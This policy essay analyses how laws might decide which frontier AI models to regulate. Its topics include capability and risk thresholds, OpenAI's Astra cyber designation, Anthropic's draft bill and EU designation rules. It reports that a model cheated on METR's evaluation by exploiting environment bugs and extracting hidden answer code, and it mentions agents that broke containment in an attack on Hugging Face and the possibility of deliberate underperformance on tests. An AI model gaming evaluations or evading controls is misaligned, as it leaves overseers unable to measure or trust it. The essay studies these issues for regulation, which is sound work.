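The formula is precise, but it would make a poor legal trigger on its own. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch reporting, gives three reasons. The first is that values are hard to compare between companies, and the second is that they miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged both problems. The third is that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published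 values, because the company calculated them with internal code. The second problem also undermined compute thresholds, since a measure of text prediction could largely miss a gain like the one from DeepSeek's V3 to R1.

OpenAI's proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the thresholds and what role governments would have, so it is closer to a shared company policy than to a law.

Domain thresholds have come closer to legislation. President Biden's executive order largely used such a definition, with compute as a stopgap. Bommasani and colleagues list a benchmark for finding software flaws as one possible legal threshold. Raman and colleagues report that at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and 27 countries and the EU announced that they intended to do the same.

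### OpenAI and Anthropic apply their own thresholds

The best current evidence of how a capability trigger works in practice comes from the companies' own frameworks, which California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a document explaining how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, but it kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the basis for its decisions.

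In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. It had been planning as though each new model could reach that level. Six months later, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out abilities at the Critical threshold in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert opinion. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all agentic use of the model.

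On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the model its final designation of Critical in cybersecurity, making it the first to reach that level. It reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws were public and Astra might have learned about them in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in a component that runs code in web browsers. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In sessions with experts, it also discovered unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and combined them into complete attacks.

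OpenAI gave no pass mark for any of these tests and based its decision on all the evidence together. Unlike with a fixed score, the company could discount a perfect result on a test that Astra might have seen before. This approach would work less well in a law, because a developer could not know in advance which results would put its model over the threshold, and a court would struggle to review the decision.

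The consequences were limited. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It planned to give the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first and to offer everyone else a version with more safeguards. In the company's own tests of attempts to bypass those safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also block legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

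The 2025 framework had stricter wording. For a model at the Critical level, it required OpenAI to halt further development until the company had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI instead paused some training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls, and restarted its large training run on August 28. Four days later, OpenAI designated Astra Critical and, in the same post, declared its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests, chose the safeguards and judged whether they were good enough.

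A developer can also rewrite its own trigger. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped its commitment not to release any model with more than a "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). In August 2026, with Astra possibly at the Critical level, the company was rewriting its framework again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). There can be good reasons for such changes, and a legislature would also have to update its thresholds, but it would do so in public, and the companies it regulates would not make the final decision. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that in July the company disbanded the team responsible for its assessments, though OpenAI says the team still exists.

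Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and the higher CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. In 2026 it judged that its models had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Like OpenAI, Anthropic both wrote its thresholds and decided whether its models had reached them.

### The same model above and below the line

Even when independent organisations do the testing, the result can depend on their method. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. METR had trouble measuring it because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, either by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods that the task prohibited. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained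 the expected answer.

METR calculated the time horizon in three ways. Counting cheating as failure, its standard practice, gave about 11.3 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

A law covering any model with a time horizon of at least 24 hours would exempt GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's standard method and cover it under the other two. The law could specify how to score cheating, but the measurements would still be too uncertain to settle whether Sol is covered. The 95% interval is 5 to 40 hours if cheating counts as failure and 13 to 11,400 hours if testers discard it, so 24 hours is inside both. The result would therefore depend on how the law treated uncertainty. Sol would be exempt under both methods if the law required confidence that a model was above the threshold, and covered under both if it required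 confidence that a model was below it.

How to score cheating depends on the danger the law addresses. A stolen answer doesn't show that a model can do a month of programming work, but if the law addresses hacking, breaking into the test environment is itself evidence of the ability, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It instead used other benchmark results, supplied by OpenAI, and the general trend in AI abilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It also judged that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This approach seems sensible, but it relies on expert judgment, which a numerical trigger is supposed to make unnecessary.

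The software around a model can matter just as much. A test harness passes tasks to the model, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI-3 test, gives results from September 2026 in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The test is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which players must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize used two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condense long conversations.

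Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. More reasoning time did not close the gap. With reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, 34 points higher than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

These puzzles don't measure danger, but tests of hacking also need a harness. With a hypothetical legal line at 80%, Astra would be covered or exempt depending on which harness the law named:

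| Model and test | Method | Result | Hypothetical line | Covered? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, time horizon | cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 24 hours | no |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, time horizon | cheating discarded | 71 hours | 24 hours | yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, time horizon | cheating counts as success | over 270 hours | 24 hours | yes |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | Standard harness | 62.7% | 80% | no |
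| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | Provider Adapter | 99.9% | 80% | yes |

Test scores are easy to compare incorrectly. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many reports, including the site's own coverage, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. A legislator who relied on those reports would have greatly overestimated how much better Astra was.

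A law could use both harnesses for different purposes. A common harness suits a coverage trigger because it is fair to competing companies and gives a predictable result. An attacker will use whatever software works best, so before a regulator decides that a model is safe enough to release without restrictions, it should look at the highest score anyone has obtained by a credible method.

### Who has to be tested

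A capability trigger is circular. The law covers a developer only if its model is above the threshold, but finding that out takes a test, which the law can't require from a developer it doesn't yet cover.

Unlike a compute estimate, a test result exists only once the developer has built the model. Bommasani and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to impose duties that apply earlier, such as rules on the training data. Developers might also decide for themselves that they are exempt. Bommasani and colleagues mention an earlier AI policy in New York, where this kind of self-assessment may have led to widespread "null compliance", with companies concluding that the rules did not apply to them.

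One reply is to presume that a new model is at least as capable as the last one. If a developer's previous model came close to a threshold, the next one would count as above it until tests showed otherwise. OpenAI did something similar when it planned as if every new model would reach High, and when it restricted work on Astra before it was sure of the Critical verdict. This works well for an established company with a series of models, but it doesn't help with a new company whose first model is highly capable, or with a company that distills someone else's model.

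The other reply is to use a measure that is easier to apply, such as compute or spending (discussed in a later section), to decide which companies must run tests. That would solve the problem, but only because another trigger would then determine coverage. The circularity is therefore a strong objection to using capability as the only coverage trigger, but a weak objection to using it as an intervention trigger, because by that stage the law already covers the developer and the regulator can order a test.

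### What testing costs a small company

The previous section described *Transformer*'s argument that testing every new model would hurt start-ups most. ARC Prize's twelve published runs of Astra, for example, at six levels of reasoning effort on two harnesses, cost almost $360,000 in total. For a developer that spent $70 million on chips for a training run of 10^26 operations, this is about 0.5% of that amount. For a start-up that trained a model with a hundredth of that compute, at perhaps $700,000, it would be about half the cost of training.

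The comparison exaggerates the burden, because a small model costs much less to run than Astra and a start-up would not need twelve runs. But the figures cover only one benchmark, and they don't include the salaries of the specialists who test whether a model can help with weapons or attacks on well-defended software.

A government could reduce the burden by doing some of the testing itself. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that American states use the equipment and expertise of federal AI institutes to run standardised evaluations. A developer could also begin with an inexpensive automated test and pay for expert sessions only if the result was close to the pass mark, so developers would avoid the full cost for most small models.

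Governments may not yet have the staff to test models' capabilities. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that until public agencies can evaluate models well, compute and cost may be the only workable proxies. They distinguish rules about how developers work, such as registering a model or documenting its risks, from rules about what developers may build or sell. They consider the burden of wrongly including a company under the first kind of rule negligible, but accept that a ban on deploying a model needs much more careful analysis. This supports introducing capability tests first for rules that restrict models, and using a cheaper trigger for routine duties.

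### Abilities that appear after release

A model's abilities can increase after it is tested, even if nobody changes the model. About a month after METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how the company raised the same model's score on the benchmark's puzzle games by letting it keep its reasoning and condense long conversations. If two settings can raise a score this much, a test before release can't show everything that users will eventually get out of a model.

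A law could set a larger safety margin and require regular retesting. Retesting works for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model if a later test finds a danger. It comes too late for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may already have copied. The margin for such a model has to be large enough before release, and regulators will largely have to guess how much other people can improve the model.

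### Who gains from a low score

Companies usually want high scores for their models. A legal threshold would change that, because a score just below the line would save a developer money and perhaps allow an earlier release. The developer could lower the score without falsifying anything, by choosing a less favourable harness, allowing less time or not improving the prompts further. Each choice might look reasonable by itself.

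Casper and colleagues note that lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. A developer with no duty to test and keep records may therefore prefer not to find out what its model can do.

OpenAI's treatment of Astra is some evidence on the other side, because the company announced an unfavourable verdict on its own model and accepted delays. But no law forced it to act on the verdict, and it decided for itself what the verdict required. In the announcement, OpenAI also told customers that Astra was better at cybersecurity than any of its earlier models. The case doesn't show how a developer would behave if the same verdict allowed a regulator to block the release.

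Outside testing is the obvious remedy. One advantage of capability tests over compute totals is that outsiders can repeat them if they have access to the model, whereas confirming training compute requires information about the developer's computers. Getting access to the model is difficult, especially for evaluators in another country, which a later section covers. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on confidential information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

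A law could give evaluators the right to publish their results and require developers to give them the least restricted version of the model. It could also put the burden of proof on the developer, as the EU does above its compute threshold. A model would then count as above the capability threshold until tests that outsiders could repeat showed otherwise, which would give the developer a reason to test thoroughly.

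## Triggers based on estimated harm

A risk threshold limits how likely a model is to cause harm and how bad the harm could be, whereas a capability threshold limits what the model can do. Two companies could offer the same model at very different levels of risk if one blocks dangerous requests and the other publishes the parameters. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, add that risk depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. For example, a model might teach a novice how a nuclear weapon works, but the risk could still be tolerable if the novice can't get the material to build one.

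### Likelihood and severity

The simplest risk estimate is

risk = probability × severity

Suppose one model has a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of causing an attack that kills 1,000 people, and another has a chance of 1 in 100 of causing an accident that kills 10. The expected toll is the same:

0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1 deaths per year

0.01 × 10 = 0.1 deaths per year

A law could instead set a severity floor and require a minimum likelihood of an event above it. With a floor of 50 deaths, only the first model can meet the trigger, and whether it does depends on the likelihood the law requires.

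| Hypothetical trigger | 1 in 10,000 chance of 1,000 deaths | 1 in 100 chance of 10 deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 0.05 expected deaths per year | met | met |
| Over 50 deaths, at any likelihood | met | not met |
| Over 50 deaths, with a yearly chance of at least 1 in 1,000 | not met | not met |

A floor reserves the government's strongest powers for disasters and leaves smaller harms to ordinary law. But it would exempt a model that was certain to cause an accident each year that killed 40 people, even though its expected toll would be 400 times that of either model in the table.

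In other industries, regulators often set different limits on likelihood for different death tolls. Koessler and colleagues cite British limits on transporting dangerous substances, under which a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of an event that kills 1,000 people is unacceptable and a chance of 1 in a million is acceptable. Under Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels, even a chance of 1 in a billion is unacceptable. The first model in the table would be at the British limit for unacceptable risk and 100,000 times above the Swiss one.

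The period over which a law counts harm also matters. A limit on harm within 12 months would fit companies' yearly planning, but developing a biological weapon can take several years, so the limit could miss an attack that a model had already made possible.

### How an estimate lands on both sides of the line

Companies have an incentive to produce low estimates. To make this harder, Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing a biological attack into five stages, from the idea to the release, and asking separate assessors about each one. Suppose one group a year attempts an attack with a model's help, and the assessors put its chance of success at each stage between 10% and 25%. The chance that it completes all five is then between

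0.10^5 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

and

0.25^5 ≈ 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

If the legal limit is 1 in 10,000, the low estimate is ten times below it and the high estimate about ten times above. Fairly modest disagreements about each stage multiply into a hundredfold range, and a developer and a regulator could each in good faith defend the estimate that suits them.

A law would therefore have to specify which part of the range counts. Raman and colleagues suggest comparing either the average estimate or the upper end with the threshold, and recommend more testing with a larger sample when the range includes the threshold. More testing can show how much a model helps, but not how many groups will try to use it. Developers know more about their models and governments know more about potential attackers, so neither can make a good estimate alone. There are also few past incidents to check an estimate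 against.

Safeguards add more uncertainty. Astra, for example, refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's bypass tests. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 20 requests would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.915^20 ≈ 83%

Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. Raman and colleagues argue that some thresholds should ignore safeguards, because attackers can get around almost all of them or remove them with further training.

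The law also needs a baseline, because cyberattacks happened before AI and it makes sense to count only the risk a model adds. But if each developer compares its new model with those already on the market, every release can appear to add little risk. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 20% would together raise it about sixfold.

### Using a risk limit to set a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose a way to use risk estimates without relying on a new estimate for every model. A regulator or company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then maps the ways a model could lead to harm and works out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the developer tests its models against it.

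The five-stage attack shows how this could work. With one attempt a year and a limit of 1 in 10,000, the average chance of success per stage, p, can rise until

p^5 = 0.0001, so p ≈ 0.16

A model would reach the capability threshold when its help raised the average chance of success to about 16%. Testers could test for this with an uplift study, which compares people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools. If two groups a year were likely to try, the threshold would fall to about 14%.

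Somebody still has to guess the number of groups, but they can do so before a particular model is ready and a company is eager to release it. Expressing the limit in deaths or dollars also makes different dangers comparable. For instance, it might show that a company's hacking threshold allows far more expected harm than its biological one. Koessler and colleagues would not base a decision on a risk estimate alone. An estimate above the limit could instead require the company to notify its board or the regulator, or to run more tests.

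The 2025 recommendations by Raman and colleagues mostly give no numbers. Their threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is crossed when a model is "substantially more useful" than sources such as the internet and scientific literature. Their example for misinformation uses x and y in place of percentages. These are closer to cautious capability thresholds than to limits on risk. They are so cautious partly because there are no reliable estimates of likelihood.

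A 2025 workbook by Wisakanto and colleagues adapts probabilistic risk assessment from other industries to estimate the harm an AI model could cause. Assessors examine the model's capabilities, its areas of knowledge and its effects on society. They estimate the likelihood and severity of each harm and combine them in a matrix that gives a risk level. Raman and colleagues consider the method highly useful but warn against relying on it alone, because assessors might then focus on dangers whose probability they can meaningfully estimate.

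### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would cover only the largest developers. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

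Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically review each developer and its models. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of one of the listed kinds would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other federal agency or official could suspend it.

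The trigger sets a numerical floor for severity but describes likelihood only in words. In the five-stage example, an attack that killed 1,000 people would be far above the floor, but the department would have to persuade a judge that a yearly chance between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 was an imminent risk. This would be even harder if the attackers needed several years to build the weapon. With an open-weight model, a court order issued once an attack was imminent would come too late.

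### Whether the federal bar is too high

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, called the draft's standard an "absurdly high bar" in comments collected by the blogger thezvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. By Calvin's reading, the department would also have to explain in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the court would have to consider the harm to the developer. He thinks the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than under existing law, partly because it would restrict the states' power to stop such a model.

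Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company had taken the threshold directly from California law, in a response quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The numbers match SB 53, but there they help determine what developers must plan for and report, while in the federal draft they determine when a court may stop a model. Copying them therefore doesn't show that they are suitable for an intervention trigger. Cimino also wrote that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" and that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power.

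thezvi also argues that the attack on Hugging Face would not have triggered anything, because it caused neither 50 deaths nor $1 billion in damage. This goes too far. The blocking power concerns the risk of harm, so the department could have argued that the same agents might do much more damage elsewhere. According to Cimino, the draft also requires developers to report a model that breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, which describes the attack well. It would probably have led to a report, but a court order would have been much less certain.

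A good argument for a high bar is that a president hostile to a particular company could easily abuse an emergency shutdown power. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI makes this point, even though he considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July. Anthropic had reason to worry about such abuse, because in June the Trump administration had ordered it to restrict foreign access to two of its models on national security grounds.

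Much depends on who has to go to court first. Under Anthropic's draft, the government needs a court order before it can stop a model. In September, a group of senators had discussed letting the government block a release and leaving the company to challenge the decision in court. Cimino, of Anthropic, compares the draft to emergency powers in occupational safety law, but thezvi points out that a court can grant a temporary order under that law without first notifying the employer. A law could set a low bar for an order lasting a few days and a higher bar for extending it, which would limit both the danger from the model and the opportunity for abuse.

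### How Anthropic's position changed

Anthropic sent Governor Newsom a letter dated October 15, the day before Politico published the federal draft. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* reports that the letter supported court orders against models that pose a "serious risk". The federal draft also requires the risk to be imminent, but the letter does not.

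After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the provisions that would override state laws, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Cimino offered only to discuss the harm threshold further. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), published by the law firm Baker Botts on November 5, still describes the original threshold.

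Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on November 30 with proposals he calls an early outline for legislation (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He wants the government to be able to block a model's release, training or internal use if it poses an unacceptable risk to society, according to ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026), though someone would still have to define "unacceptable".

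Amodei suggests controlling the pace of the whole industry by either capping the compute companies use for AI research or blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. He prefers the second option because it rewards companies for making their models safer. It resembles the approach of Koessler and colleagues, since developers would know the relevant capabilities in advance and nobody would have to prove that a disaster was imminent. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he also wants states to be free to set stricter rules than the federal government, whereas the October draft would have overridden some state rules.

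### California's emergency shutdown

California's November recommendations would let state officials order the immediate shutdown of an AI system they consider dangerous. According to CalMatters, the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Refusal is much easier to establish than the probability of harm, because officials can tell the company what to do and see whether it complies. Requiring refusal also protects a cooperative company from losing its product over a disputed estimate. The power helps less if the company tries to contain the system and fails, or if the damage happens before anyone notices.

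The legislature would have to define the danger that justifies a shutdown. The panel limited its report to catastrophic risk, which SB 53 already defines using the same figures as Anthropic's draft. If the legislature used this definition for the shutdown power, it would reintroduce the minimum harm threshold that critics oppose in the federal draft.

The panel also wants the state to license auditors and to consider assigning them to companies. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. Anthropic's federal draft would require evaluators only to register, and Bullock expects they would compete to offer the least demanding audits. Because defensible estimates can differ by a factor of a hundred, an auditor could please a client without reporting anything false.

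Another recommendation would require developers to demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency. In its October letter, Anthropic opposed requiring "kill switches" for entire models and argued that disabling a single agent or cutting off a customer would be more effective. That seems right when one customer misuses a model, but less so for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which involved about 700 agents.

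## Designation by a public authority

Designation is a decision by a public authority that a named model or company falls under an obligation. Like California's proposed shutdown order, it depends on officials' judgment of a particular case, but they make that judgment much earlier, when deciding which models carry extra duties. Designation can cover a model that a compute threshold would miss, without waiting for the legislature to agree on a better threshold.

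The EU's AI Act uses designation to supplement its compute threshold. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order sets no compute threshold and leaves designation to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency.

### Contesting the EU's presumption

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model can be classified as having systemic risk without relying on the compute presumption. Technical tools such as benchmarks can show that it has high-impact capabilities, or the European Commission can decide that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

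Article 52 formally ties the duty to notify the Commission to this capability test, not to compute. A company whose model took 5 × 10^24 operations to train but matches the best models on the market should therefore notify the Commission too. But it has little incentive to conclude this about its own model, even if it advertises the model as equal to the best. Above 10^25 operations, the model is presumed to meet the test, so the company must notify the Commission regardless of its own opinion of the model.

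The presumption concerns capability, but Article 52 phrases the rebuttal in terms of risk. The developer has to show that its model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. A company could take this to mean that it can cite its safeguards, but the Commission's guidelines rule that out. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so the company should expect a refusal and would then have to persuade a court that the Commission's interpretation of the Act is wrong.

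An inefficient developer has a better case. If its model took 2 × 10^25 operations to train but scores far below the leading models, the developer can submit the scores, and the Commission can release the model from the extra duties. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, so a company could wait a long time for a decision.

### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model that took less than 10^25 operations to train, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. The alert must describe the facts and give the panel's reasons.

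The drafting is slightly inconsistent. The only alerts Article 52 mentions as a basis for designation are those about a concrete risk, so an alert that a small model has caught up with the frontier may not count. This probably makes little difference, because the Commission can consider the same facts on its own initiative.

Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria that the Commission must take into account, according to *Annex 13*, a copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. DeepSeek's R1 is a useful example for applying them because it matched OpenAI's best reasoning model on a mathematics competition with about a third of the EU's threshold compute. The example is hypothetical because the EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out.

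| Criterion in Annex XIII | What it would show about R1 |
| --- | --- |
| Number of parameters | 37 billion in use on each token |
| Quality or size of the training data | 14.8 trillion tokens for the base model |
| Training compute, or estimated cost, time or energy | about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for the base model, plus about 5% more chip-hours |
| Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each | text only |
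| Benchmarks and evaluations, including adaptability to new tasks, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | 80% on the mathematics competition, up from 39% for V3 |
| Impact on the EU market through reach, which the Act presumes at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | hard to count, because anyone can run a copy |
| Number of registered end-users | hard to count for the same reason |

Parameters, data and compute describe what went into a model, and all three would make R1 look less capable than it was, so the case for designation would rest almost entirely on its test results. The annex gives the criteria no weights, and Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, calls only for an "overall assessment". The Commission could reasonably treat R1's scores as proof that the model had reached the frontier, or decide that one mathematics competition is weak evidence of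 general ability.

A model with 10,000 registered business users is presumed to have a high impact on the market, but that is only one of seven criteria, so reaching that number doesn't by itself settle the classification. The European Commission has indicated in its answers to common questions that autonomy or the use of tools "can be decisive" for models that power AI agents.

After the Commission designates a model below the threshold, the developer must wait six months before it can ask for a reassessment, and the request must give new, objective and detailed reasons. If the Commission upholds the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and OpenAI began releasing the more capable Astra in September, so a model could be out of date before its developer could make a first request. Article 52 gives no similar right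 to reassessment to a developer whose rebuttal the Commission has rejected.

It is unclear whether the Commission has yet designated a model below the threshold or accepted a rebuttal. Article 52 requires it to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, but the list doesn't have to include the reasons for each entry. A model would not appear on it if the Commission had accepted its developer's rebuttal. Developers could therefore learn very little from even a complete list about how the Commission applies its criteria.

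### Designation as a backstop for compute

The Commission's guidelines give indicative criteria for determining systemic risk but no exhaustive method, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*. In October 2025, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, released six studies by outside experts with more detailed proposals. The Commission expects the studies to inform its work under the Act, but they don't represent its position (European Commission, 2025).

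In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend keeping compute as the main trigger but raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They expect the lower threshold to cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. The higher one is meant to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, few enough for a regulator to examine properly. The Commission could still designate a smaller model that turned out to pose a systemic risk, which is their answer to Hooker's objection that small models increasingly outperform large ones.

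Designating models individually works if efficient models are exceptions. But if McCandlish is right about the Claude models of 2026, a threshold of 10^26 would leave most of them outside the presumption, and the Commission might have to designate some of the world's leading models one at a time. Raising the threshold would also shift the burden of proof for models between the current threshold and the new one. The Commission would have to argue for including them, whereas now their developers have to argue for an exemption. It would spend less time on mediocre models and more on efficient ones, which are harder to find.

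Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could catch developers that understate their compute by comparing each model's benchmark results with its reported compute and investigating any model that did unusually well for its compute. The same check would also find very efficient models whose developers reported compute honestly, and these models are good candidates for designation.

### A benchmark score for the legal test

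Another of the six studies, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), tries to measure high-impact capabilities directly. It would combine a model's results on existing benchmarks into one score and compare that score with a reference model's. The regulator would choose a reference model that it considered just on the border of having high-impact capabilities. The paper's example is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

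The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method for finding patterns in large tables. The regulator would start with a table of many models' scores and look for the weighted sum that best captures the differences between the models. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, so this sum can serve as a measure of general ability. Using more than 30 models and four benchmarks, Hobbhahn and colleagues obtained

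score = 2.60 K + 3.27 S + 2.30 M + 1.98 P − 5.25

where K, S, M and P are the fractions of correct answers on tests of general knowledge, difficult science questions, mathematics and programming. GPT-4o scores 0.99, which becomes the threshold.

Consider a model that gets 70% on knowledge, 50% on science, 50% on mathematics and 85% on programming:

1.82 + 1.635 + 1.15 + 1.683 − 5.25 ≈ 1.04

This model is above the threshold. If it had scored 47% on the science questions, its total would have been about 0.94 and it would have been exempt. A difference of three percentage points on one benchmark can easily come from chance or a slightly different prompt, so the regulator would still need to use judgment near the threshold, but it could use the score to settle most cases far from the threshold with little effort.

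Hobbhahn and colleagues would test in stages to keep costs down. In their illustration, a model that scored below 65% on the knowledge test would need no further testing, and only models that passed the early stages would take the expensive tests of programming agents. Their rule of thumb is whether a benchmark costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. ARC Prize's runs of Astra cost many times more than $1,000, so a start-up could afford this kind of screening.

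The study also considers developers that deliberately do badly on the tests. The regulator would specify exactly how to run each test. If the regulator got substantially better results using the developer's own method, its result would replace the developer's. It could also keep some test questions hidden.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so it requires the kind of comparison this score provides. The score fits the Act's purpose less well because, like any general index, it doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave open whether their method would be suitable for classifying models under Article 51.

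### The NSA's classified threshold

President Trump signed the American order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", on June 2, 2026. Austin and Barsky (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, call it a notable shift for an administration that had championed a nearly hands-off approach.

The order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at advanced cyber operations. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* gives the deadline as August 1. According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, the NSA director makes the determination after consulting officials including the National Cyber Director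 and the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

Developers know that the test concerns cybersecurity, but the measurement process is secret. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expects it to operate as a classified intelligence function rather than through public rulemaking, in which an agency normally publishes a draft and invites comments. Developers may discuss with the government whether a model is in scope. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that the final decision belongs to an intelligence agency, not a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

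Being covered has few direct legal consequences, because early access for the government remains voluntary. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) gives 30 days as the maximum for this access, but accounts differ on what follows. Breaking Defense (2026) says it is the model's public release, whereas Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) says it is release to "trusted partners", which the developer and the agencies would select together. If Roll Call is right, the partners would get the model after the government, and the public could wait longer than 30 days.

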